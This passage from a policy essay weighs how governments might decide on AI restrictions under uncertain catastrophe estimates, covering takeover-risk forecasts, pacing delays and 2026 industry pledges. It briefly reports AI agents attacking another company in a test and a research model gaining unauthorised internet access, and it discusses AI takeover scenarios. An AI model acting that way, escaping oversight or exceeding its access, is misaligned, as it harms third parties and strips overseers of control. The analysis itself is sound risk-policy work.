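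But the same dependence is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. This claim compares the risk under two policies, and it is hard to see how anyone could support it without the kind of judgement they reject. Another reader objects that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader agrees but wants the policies to do more good than harm if the risk is high as well, which is much harder.

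### Resilience

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to a summary of the essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they prefer resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", to restricting who can have the technology. They also want research that would reduce the uncertainty.

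In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give AI more weight than in their earlier work. They call it transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They want many defences against AI risk, of which alignment is only one, and they consider resilience the most neglected. They also want to reform institutions. For instance, if AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how regulators could test drugs faster. They now accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, although in 2024 they told governments to reject restrictions on AI development.

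Resilience is attractive when the risk depends on what others do. A hospital's backup generator works whether a domestic or foreign AI model attacked the power grid, and it is also useful in a storm. The generator is mostly what Ehrlich and Becker call self-insurance, which reduces the loss from an attack rather than its probability. The government can therefore buy it without first predicting how rivals will react.

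Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American power, water and other critical systems are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect them against the risks. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI risks and how well it could cope and adapt. A government could use these indicators to find its weakest points without forecasting catastrophe. But governments have been slow to invest in fixing such weaknesses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes this to a sluggish federal government and to the fact that intervening against AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large.

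Resilience has a limit, because a society can't recover from its own extinction. If AI far more capable than people escaped control, measures such as backup generators would probably not help much. Anyone who relies mainly on resilience is therefore assuming that such a disaster is unlikely, or that other policies wouldn't prevent it.

### Precaution when nobody can quantify the risk

Some lawyers draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that governments have long regulated dangers they could only guess at, including pandemics and genetic modification. When a new technology might cause a catastrophe and nobody can calculate the risk, Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Tokson thinks this calls for meaningful AI regulation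 now.

Tokson also thinks the risk is less mysterious than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Like Growiec and Prettner, Tokson would multiply separate estimates, in this case the chances that someone builds superhuman AI, that it is misaligned, and that it then wipes people out. Some evidence bears on each, such as existing AI systems that pursued the wrong goal and the many species humans have driven extinct. This evidence makes the danger more credible but doesn't establish how probable it is. If each of the three estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction.

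*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes rules for how American agencies should assess catastrophic risks, and rejects both precaution and maximin. In one example, a heart drug would almost certainly save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious danger to millions. A regulator following maximin would ban the drug. Regulators also can't use precaution alone to decide which danger to guard against, because there are often dangers on both sides. Research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or start it, and AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity.

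Maximin has a further problem when every policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome. Phillips-Robins notes that no policy can rule out a pandemic, so maximin can't help an official choose between policies that would make one less likely. The original racing example is an even bigger problem for Tokson's argument, because a catastrophe is worth 5 after racing and 0 after regulation. Racing therefore has the better worst outcome, and maximin would choose it even if regulation cut the risk from 30% to one in a million.

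Tokson's conclusion depends on "worst case" meaning the highest risk that each policy might carry. This is maxmin expected utility with a separate range of probabilities for each policy, so the regulator still has to set the limits of each range.

Phillips-Robins thinks officials should use probabilities openly, because they can't avoid betting on them. Someone who takes the New York subway is acting as if an attack that day is very unlikely, even if they refuse to name a figure. A government that does nothing about AI is also betting that doing nothing is best. This is a good argument against pretending to be neutral, but a government's choice is very weak evidence of what probability, if any, it assigns to catastrophe. With the original payoffs and a 5% risk under regulation, a government that regulates is acting as if racing carries a risk above about 25%. It could believe the risk is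 30% or 90%, or have no figure in mind.

Phillips-Robins also doesn't fully trust the numbers. When a calculation depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, a small change in the estimate of either one can reverse the answer. Phillips-Robins therefore argues that agencies should start with a cost-benefit analysis but also explain convincingly in words why the policy would work.

### Looking for policies that hold up in many scenarios

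Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 2000s, is based on the idea that choosing a policy may require only a rough idea of the probability. Water agencies have used it to plan for droughts. An analyst tests a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of scenarios in a computer model, without first deciding how likely each one is. The analyst then looks for what the failures have in common and changes the policy to deal with it. The analyst considers probabilities only at the end, by asking how likely a remaining failure would have to be for another policy to be better.

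Suppose a government is worried about an AI-assisted attack on its power grid. The table gives the total loss, including the cost of the policy, in billions of dollars for three made-up scenarios.

| Policy | No attack | Attack using a domestic AI model | Attack using a foreign AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Restrict domestic models | 15 | 15 | 115 |
| Strengthen the grid | 5 | 25 | 25 |

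The government wants to keep its loss below 30 in every scenario. Restricting domestic models fails if the attacker uses a foreign one. Strengthening the grid always meets the goal, although it produces the lowest loss only if the attack uses a foreign model. The government can therefore choose it without knowing how likely an attack is or where the model would come from. This is the sort of policy Narayanan and Kapoor are looking for, but it would still waste 5 if there were no attack and the grid had no other weaknesses.

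The government's choice changes if we add a scenario in which developers lose control of a domestic system. The loss is then 1,000 unless the government has restricted such systems. Strengthening the grid doesn't help, so the loss under that policy is 1,005. If the government does both, it loses 40 if there is an attack with a foreign model and 20 in every other scenario, including this one. No option now keeps the loss below 30 in every scenario, but doing both has by far the smallest worst loss. An opponent of restrictions can leave the new scenario out as too speculative, and a supporter can insist on including it.

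The final step of robust decision making makes this disagreement easier to examine. Domestic attacks aside, adding the restriction to a stronger grid costs 15 when developers keep control and saves 985 when they would have lost it, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of losing control is above 1.5%. If the restriction prevented only half of such disasters, the chance would have to be above 3%. The government only needs to know whether the chance is above the relevant threshold. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction were 0.38% and 3%. If those figures applied here, only the group with the 3% estimate would find a restriction that removed the whole risk worthwhile.

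### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues keep the probabilities and try to improve how people arrive at them. They base their approach on an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One request gives insurers something definite to estimate by describing a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of explosive, a stated amount of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest.

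For AI, an agency would send scenarios like this one to separate underwriters, who would estimate the risk and revise their estimates as real events occurred. The agency would combine the estimates and publish the result with each scenario. If the underwriters expected an event once in 200 years and put the loss at $100 billion, the event would add $0.5 billion a year to the estimated risk. An analyst who considered only past disasters would leave that amount out.

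A frightening story might lead the underwriters to exaggerate a scenario's expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues consider how inflated estimates affect the identification of a "red line event", a scenario whose expected loss would make a regulator ban or delay AI. In their model, a single bad estimate distorts the average most when there are few other estimates. Suppose a regulator would delay AI if the average estimate for one kind of catastrophe exceeded $10 billion a year. If the first scenario is estimated at $2 billion and the second at an inflated $60 billion, the average is $31 billion and the regulator acts. If the inflated estimate comes after nineteen estimates of $2 billion, the average is only $4.9 billion. Averaging would also dilute a high estimate that was justified.

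Their other safeguard is to keep the writers and underwriters apart. People who have spent weeks inventing a disaster may come to find it plausible, while underwriters who see only the finished story can judge it with more detachment. If a writer makes the disaster ten times as large and the underwriters judge it a tenth as likely, the expected loss stays the same. Separation helps if underwriters become more accurate as the imagined disaster grows, as Carpenter and colleagues assume. Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to doubt that assumption, since underwriters have no claims from AI catastrophes to learn from. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there are no real losses to check the estimates against.

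The scenarios may be useful even if the estimates are poor. In one, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a poison and spreads it on the New York subway. A government that read this scenario could monitor AI systems for such requests, watch laboratories for the materials and prepare to warn passengers. Carpenter and colleagues add that a horrifying scenario should not automatically lead to the strictest regulation, and that analysts should consider how people would probably respond. Some scenarios might have to stay secret, because terrorists or misaligned AI systems could learn from them.

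### When a rough ranking is enough

Someone who wants to leave probabilities out can reply that governments often only need to rank policies by risk. If two testing rules cost the same and one catches every fault the other does and more, the government should choose the stricter one, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Cheap measures with other benefits, such as backups for the power grid, are also easy to justify.

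Ranking policies by safety isn't enough to choose between them when the safer one has large drawbacks. In the racing example, regulation was always the safer policy, but it was worth adopting only if it reduced the risk enough. Similarly, a government that knows Gan's common rule makes AI safer still has to estimate how much safer before it can decide whether the rule is worth years of delay, and the experts' estimates for each plan are disputed.

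Governments can also take reversible steps. They could require tests for two years and let the rule lapse if inspectors find nothing, or delay a release for a month while evaluators investigate a fault. These decisions need less evidence because a mistake does less harm. The case for them is strongest when a government expects to learn something useful before it has to decide again.

Some choices can't be reversed. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall every copy. A government can end a pause on schedule but may not be able to regain a lead it lost to a rival in the meantime. Waiting for better evidence also has lasting effects in these cases, and a government can't compare waiting with acting without a rough estimate of how much each would change the risk.

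## How far policy would change the odds

Several researchers have published rough estimates of how far policy would change the odds, usually by giving the probability of an AI takeover under each of several plans. In a takeover, AI systems take control from people, who can't get it back. By these estimates, policy matters enormously. But most of the estimates come from a handful of people who work together, and nobody has yet seen what any of the plans would do.

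### One estimate for each plan

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranked five plans by the political will they need. In Plan A, countries cooperate closely to develop AI in a slow, controlled way over about ten years. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a largely indifferent company does what it can with limited computing power, and in Plan E hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk. Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

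Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, which has its own, slightly different Plans A to D. Eli Lifland, another of its six co-authors, estimated what would happen if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the results. In this table, takeoff is the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that is capable of taking over.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future |
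|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China and use the time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 10% |

Plans B and C+ have the same chance of a great future, although B carries a lower risk of takeover. *AI 2040* rates Plan B's risk of war as high. A policy can therefore reduce the risk of takeover without making a great future more likely.

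Lifland's co-authors disagree about the level of risk. Under Plan D, their estimates run from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo). Under Plan C, Greenblatt estimates about 20% and Kokotajlo about 70%. But the two are much closer on how much moving from Plan D to Plan C would reduce the risk, which is about 25 percentage points for Greenblatt and 20 for Kokotajlo. A government could therefore choose between those plans without deciding whether Greenblatt or Kokotajlo was right about the level of risk.

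Individual estimates vary less for Plan A than for Plan D, ranging from 19% to 30%. Moving from D to A would remove at least 60 percentage points of risk by Kokotajlo's estimates and at most 26 by Greenblatt's. The experts in the Atlantic survey also disagreed less about stronger policies, which gave a government averse to ambiguity an extra reason to act. The same would apply here if these few people represented the range of informed opinion.

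Agreement among the six is probably weaker evidence than agreement among six strangers would be, because they all chose to spend months writing about how to prevent a takeover, discussed the plans with one another, and recommend Plan A. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting a policy's effects in a world close to superhuman AI with predicting how best to fight a third world war.

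### A safety-case regime on paper and in practice

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes a regime in which the government sets a limit on risk, and outside assessors with full access to the AI companies estimate how much risk each one is running. The paper puts the risk of AI takeover at 75% if development goes at full speed and about 40% under the regime, with the United States still ahead of China.

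Gan later built these figures into a model of racing developers, but the AI Futures Project offered them only "for the sake of example", as numbers that imaginary assessors might arrive at. They are more optimistic than Lifland's estimate of 55% for domestic regulation, published a month earlier. That estimate is a median over good and bad versions of the policy, while the example figures are for a regime that is assumed to work.

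The example converts a total risk of 40% into a limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. If each company runs a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%. But the regime is meant to slow the takeoff, and over 30 months the same limit would allow a total of about 60%. A government that wanted to keep the total near 40% would have to tighten the monthly limit as the takeoff got longer, or count on companies to stay well below it.

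In November, the same organisation published a much less favourable view. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue. They would probably approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before, but with the assessors' approval. Westover also points out that someone could steal a company's algorithms before it deployed anything, which a check on deployment would miss.

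If Westover is right, the risk under a safety-case regime in practice could be close to 75%. So the 35-point reduction is at best the effect of a regime that works. A government deciding whether to pass a law needs the average effect of the regimes the law might produce, weighted by how likely each one is.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from a larger and more varied group, though they bear on the question less directly. AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) answered a survey between May 19 and June 10, 2026. In one question, they estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable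 assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts think faster progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2050 or 2100. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

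An expert's 2% for the slow scenario averages over different reasons progress might be slow, such as governments holding developers back, the technology turning out to be hard, or investors losing patience. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of slowing AI down through policy. If AI stalls because it is hard to improve, there may never be a system capable of causing such a catastrophe, but if a government stops developers from building what they already know how to build, the danger could return when the restriction ends. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, so even the slow one leaves 70 years for powerful systems to arrive.

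The panel's 10% is far below Lifland's 75% for an unrestrained race. Part of the gap comes from the wording, because a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill a tenth of humanity, and a terrorist could use AI to kill that many without a takeover. I doubt this explains most of the gap.

The difference matters for policy even if everyone agrees that slower is safer. In the original racing example, racing was worth 100 without a catastrophe and 5 with one. Suppose regulation could cut the risk from 10% to 2%, the panel's two figures for 2100. It would be worth giving up just under 8% of AI's benefits. With Lifland's figures for Plans D and A, it would be worth giving up about 60%.

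### How much time different policies buy

Another way to estimate a policy's effect is to work out how long it would delay dangerous AI, and then how much the extra time would reduce the risk. The delay is easier to study. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delays from several measures that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had announced or proposed the day before. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a rougher estimate for a cap on the computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable.

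| Policy | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one large training run six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
| Cap capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

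The six-week delay applies only to pretraining, the long first stage in which an AI system learns from a huge body of data. The company's other research continues during the delay, so it loses very little time overall. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

A waiting period stops a company from immediately using each new model to help build the next one. The figures for waits of 60 to 90 days are based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Companies could avoid much of the delay if they could release minor updates without waiting.

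All these figures are uncertain, and the waiting-period estimates are medians of wide distributions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the group's model moved its median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, many times longer than any delay in the table. The estimated delays can still be useful, because a model can be wrong about when something will happen and still be roughly right about how much a given rule would delay it. Many errors shift the dates with and without the rule equally, so they cancel out. An error about how strongly AI speeds up AI research would not cancel out, because a waiting period acts on that speedup. Lifland and colleagues' earlier comparison of waiting periods with compute caps, posted on the forum LessWrong, used the same model, so it isn't an independent check.

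The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. The AI Futures Project expects a fixed limit on research compute to cause most of its delay while AI is still fairly weak. It would prefer the delay to come later, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. A rule barring companies from using their newest models for research has more of its effect then. In Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days postpones the automation of AI research by two months and the later milestone by up to five, so up to three months of the delay falls between the two.

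### What an extra month is worth

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes the most prominent claim about the second step. Amodei believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment. In Amodei's view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what goes wrong from today's models.

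Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China does not allow that much time without an international agreement. Larsen and Dean also call the year that their own cap would gain "most likely insufficient" to prevent a takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more lasting. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because a fall from 75% to 40% would be a great reduction that still left a terrible risk.

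Gan's model of racing developers gives a rate for converting time into risk. At the speed of the race, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 8.3%, or 0.083. Starting from a 75% risk (a cumulative hazard of 1.386), a month's delay would bring the risk down to

$$1-e^{-(1.386-0.083)}\approx 72.8\%,$$

a fall of about two percentage points. Three days would lower it by about a fifth of a point. At the same rate, the four weeks from a 14-day waiting period would be worth two points, and the 3.5 to 5 months from the longer one would be worth 8 to 13.

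This is only an illustration, because Gan derived the rate for developers who slow their research down, whereas a company that postpones a training run keeps its researchers working. The rate also falls as developers go slower. At a constant 8.3%, a year's delay would cut the risk from 75% to about 32%, but Gan calculates a risk of 47% under a rule that adds at most 12 months.

Gan fitted the model to the 75% and 40% in the AI Futures Project's example, so multiplying that group's delays by Gan's rate is also somewhat circular. The result mostly reproduces the group's own illustrative guess.

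Lifland's table of plans offers another rough check, and it suggests that time alone can't be what matters most. Plan C's takeoff is only about five weeks longer than Plan D's, yet its risk is 15 points lower. If the extra time explained the whole difference, each month would be worth about 39% of hazard. On the same assumption, the nearly five months added between Plan C and Plan C+ would be worth about 2.5% each, and the four and a half years added between Plan C+ and Plan A would be worth about 0.9% a month. The takeoff lengths are rounded, so the 39% could easily be off by a factor of two, but a month would still be worth far more between Plans D and C than between Plans C+ and A.

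The likely explanation is that the plans differ in what people do with the time. Plan D requires companies to spend only 1% of their resources on safety. According to Hamamoto, Lifland allows for 200 years of work by safety researchers under Plan D and a million years under Plan A. A government that copied a plan's delay but not its safety work should expect a much smaller reduction in risk than the full plan would bring.

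A long pause might even make things worse. Chips that nobody was using to develop AI would pile up, and the AI Futures Project warns that this could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. In that case, gaining months at the beginning would mean losing some at the end, when they are most valuable.

### Political will as a hidden cause

Greenblatt ranked plans by the political will they need, which makes it hard to tell how much the plans themselves would reduce the risk. Leaders willing to sign an international agreement on AI are probably also willing to fund safety research, listen to warnings and stop a dangerous project. Some of these actions would lower the risk even if the agreement fell through. An estimate of the risk given a plan can therefore be evidential rather than causal, as in the example of the cautious countries that regulated.

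The difference in risk between cases with and without an agreement can be much larger than the agreement's own effect. Suppose careful and careless leaders are equally likely. With careful leaders, the risk is 22% if there is an agreement and 30% if there isn't. With careless leaders, it is 80% either way, because they cheat. Careful leaders reach an agreement nine times in ten, and careless ones once in ten. The risk is then about 28% when there is an agreement and 75% when there isn't, which matches the figures Lifland gives for Plans A and D. Yet the agreement itself lowers the risk by 8 points under careful leaders and not at all under careless ones, an average of 4 points.

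I doubt that the true effect behind Lifland's 47-point difference is only 4 points. The two plans differ enormously in time and safety work, which is a good reason to expect a real effect, and Lifland asked what would happen if the country attempted each plan, which is closer to the causal question. But someone estimating the odds under Plan A will naturally picture the sort of government that would attempt it, and the published figures don't separate the effect of that government from the effect of its policy.

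The bias can also go the other way, making strict policies seem less effective than they are. Amodei called for a slowdown partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test. If governments adopt strict policies mainly after frightening incidents like this, those policies will be most common when AI is proving hard to control. The risk under them would then look high compared with the risk in calmer circumstances.

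Better questions would help with this. A survey could describe one government and one set of companies, and ask how the risk would change if a 90-day waiting period came into force for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a court ruling. This question would replace the one about the risk under Plan A. The expert panel could answer the same question for its two scenarios. If the experts' fivefold difference shrank to twofold when a law was the only cause of slow progress, governments would know that much of the original gap came from the technology.

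### Forecasts that can be checked

Even the answer to a better question is a judgement that nobody can check against a series of catastrophes. The steps between a policy and a catastrophe are easier to check.

It is easiest to observe whether a policy delays AI at all. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors measure the capabilities of companies' internal models on a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the rules according to what they find. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor confirm the figures. With both kinds of data, a forecaster could predict how much a waiting period would slow a company's progress over six months, and others could check the prediction. A delay of several months should be detectable, though one of two or three days would be too small to distinguish from noise.

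The companies that volunteer for a waiting period may be the ones that would have slowed down anyway. A government running a trial could avoid this by drawing lots to decide which company starts first, but with only a few leading companies, the result would still be imprecise.

Amodei's claim depends on whether extra time makes AI safer, which is harder to find out. Researchers could compare models of similar capability that received different amounts of safety work, and count how often each one cheats on tasks, deceives its overseers or tries to get around a security measure. Forecasters could predict how far another six months of safety work would lower those rates. Companies would have an incentive to train their models to pass the specific tests used, so the evaluators would need to keep some tests secret.

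Some scorable forecasts already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects losses of $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Only the forecast for the scenario that comes about can be scored. If progress is rapid and losses in 2028 are $35 billion, the experts will have overestimated how much rapid progress adds to cybercrime losses, perhaps because defenders adapted better than they expected.

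The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because both models were already public. The forecast covers only whether governments will act, while a single headline probability of catastrophe also depends on what their action would achieve.

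People who forecast cybercrime and test results well would not thereby prove that they can forecast a takeover. An AI system that behaves well while it is weak might behave differently once it could take control, and no record of smaller failures can rule that out. The intermediate results would be more useful for showing that a claim is wrong. If a year of intensive work left models of a given capability just as likely to deceive their overseers as before, it would be hard to keep believing that another year would greatly reduce the risk.

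## Whether rivals follow one developer's restraint

How much a plan would reduce the risk depends on what everyone outside the plan does. If one developer slows down, its rivals may slow too, carry on as before, or speed up to take the lead. Worldview C, in which regulation makes a catastrophe more likely, assumes that careless rivals would take the lead.

### What each approach predicts

A government with a fixed prior needs no separate theory of how rivals will behave, because each worldview already includes one. Evidence that rivals slow down would shift weight away from worldview C. A government whose set of probabilities changes with its decision would keep both friendly and hostile responses in the set until a commitment ruled one out, and an announcement with nothing behind it shouldn't do that. Talk could still matter, as published forecasts do, because a widely believed prediction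 that nobody will slow down can be self-fulfilling. People who favour resilience have the least need to know how rivals will respond, since their measures help in either case.

The game-theoretic models give firmer predictions, but those predictions conflict. In Tan's model, each player deploys because it assumes its rival will, so restraint gains nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a developer may match a rival's restraint if the hazard is high enough and the developer can see what the rival is doing. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly even when one developer almost stops.

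In Gan's model, if one developer slows slightly, whether its rivals slow down or speed up depends partly on how many developers there are. With three or more, a month's lead now raises the remaining rivals' odds of winning by more than it did before, which gives them a reason to hurry. They are also more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down. With $N$ developers, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times the value each developer keeps whether or not it wins. This condition always holds with two developers, but the prize must be more than eight times that value with four developers and more than fifteen times with five. A slight slowdown by one of many developers may therefore lead the others to speed up.

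### What companies promised in 2026

| Date | Step | Limit on speed | Who was bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its commitments to pause on its own | Removes a possible one | Anthropic |
| July | Employees ask for tools to pace development | None | Nobody |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Temporary | OpenAI |
| September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and promises to admit evaluators | None | Anthropic |
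| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Temporary | OpenAI |
| 29 September | White House Accord | None | Six companies, "morally" |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay and a 14-day wait | On one training run and on the research use of new models | Anthropic |

Every actual limit on speed in the table applied only to the company that adopted it, and the one agreement among several companies did not limit speed.

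The Next Web reported in November that critics who called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited its February decision. The decision fits the racing models well, because a promise to stop alone puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when rivals keep going. It is little evidence of how rivals respond, since nobody knows whether the promise ever slowed them.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Senior people at rival companies therefore agreed in public that they might need to slow down together.

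The statement also says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for it before the government got involved. Although the statement binds nobody, such common knowledge is useful if developers are in a game of trust, but much less useful if each would race whatever the others did.

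### Two pauses at OpenAI and a call to slow down

OpenAI's first pause came after a swarm of its agents attacked another company. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would act alone, giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the second and third steps would limit speed, and Anthropic could take neither by itself. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training.

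OpenAI's public reply was friendly. Before the White House meeting, Open Magazine ran a headline saying that both Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were calling for slower development. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, about a week after Axios had covered Amodei's essay. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. After such an accident, OpenAI would probably have stopped even without the essay, so the timing doesn't show that it was following Anthropic's example.

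OpenAI also kept the rest of its business running during the pause. On 29 September, with two days of the pause left, it held a developer conference and launched a range of products, including a new personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman said the company would postpone its stock market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

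### The White House Accord

On the same day, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the agreement's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. This monitoring should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by a model to get into systems it shouldn't. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the safeguards, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports.

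These are sensible controls for a company. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so in the model it does not slow the race. Its audits might lower the risk by making safety research more productive, but racing developers would then go faster, which would cancel 26% to 34% of that reduction. Turning the four layers into law, as the accord allows for, would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

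Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Amodei signed the pact but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it more like a final step, announcing that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Developers continued to release models rapidly. Google DeepMind gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks, a period that began at almost the same time as the accord. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two months after Amodei, its chief executive, had called for a slowdown. These releases did not break the accord or contradict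 Amodei, who had said that progress would still seem fast.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic made its most concrete move in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic was prepared to extend it. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

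Anthropic's delay is closer to one developer's restraint as defined in the models than OpenAI's September pause, which followed an accident. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. A commenter on the same page adds that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

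But Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which makes the sacrifice look much smaller. Such a short delay gives rivals little to match or exploit, so their response would be hard to see whichever prediction was right. A longer halt would be a better test, but a company worried about its lead is least likely to try that kind of restraint.

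Rivals' publicly known reactions so far are mostly statements. Two days after the announcement, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described OpenAI as a company that also wants to pace. A better time to look for changes in rivals' behavior will be January, when Anthropic's training is due to begin.

### Spreading restraint by example

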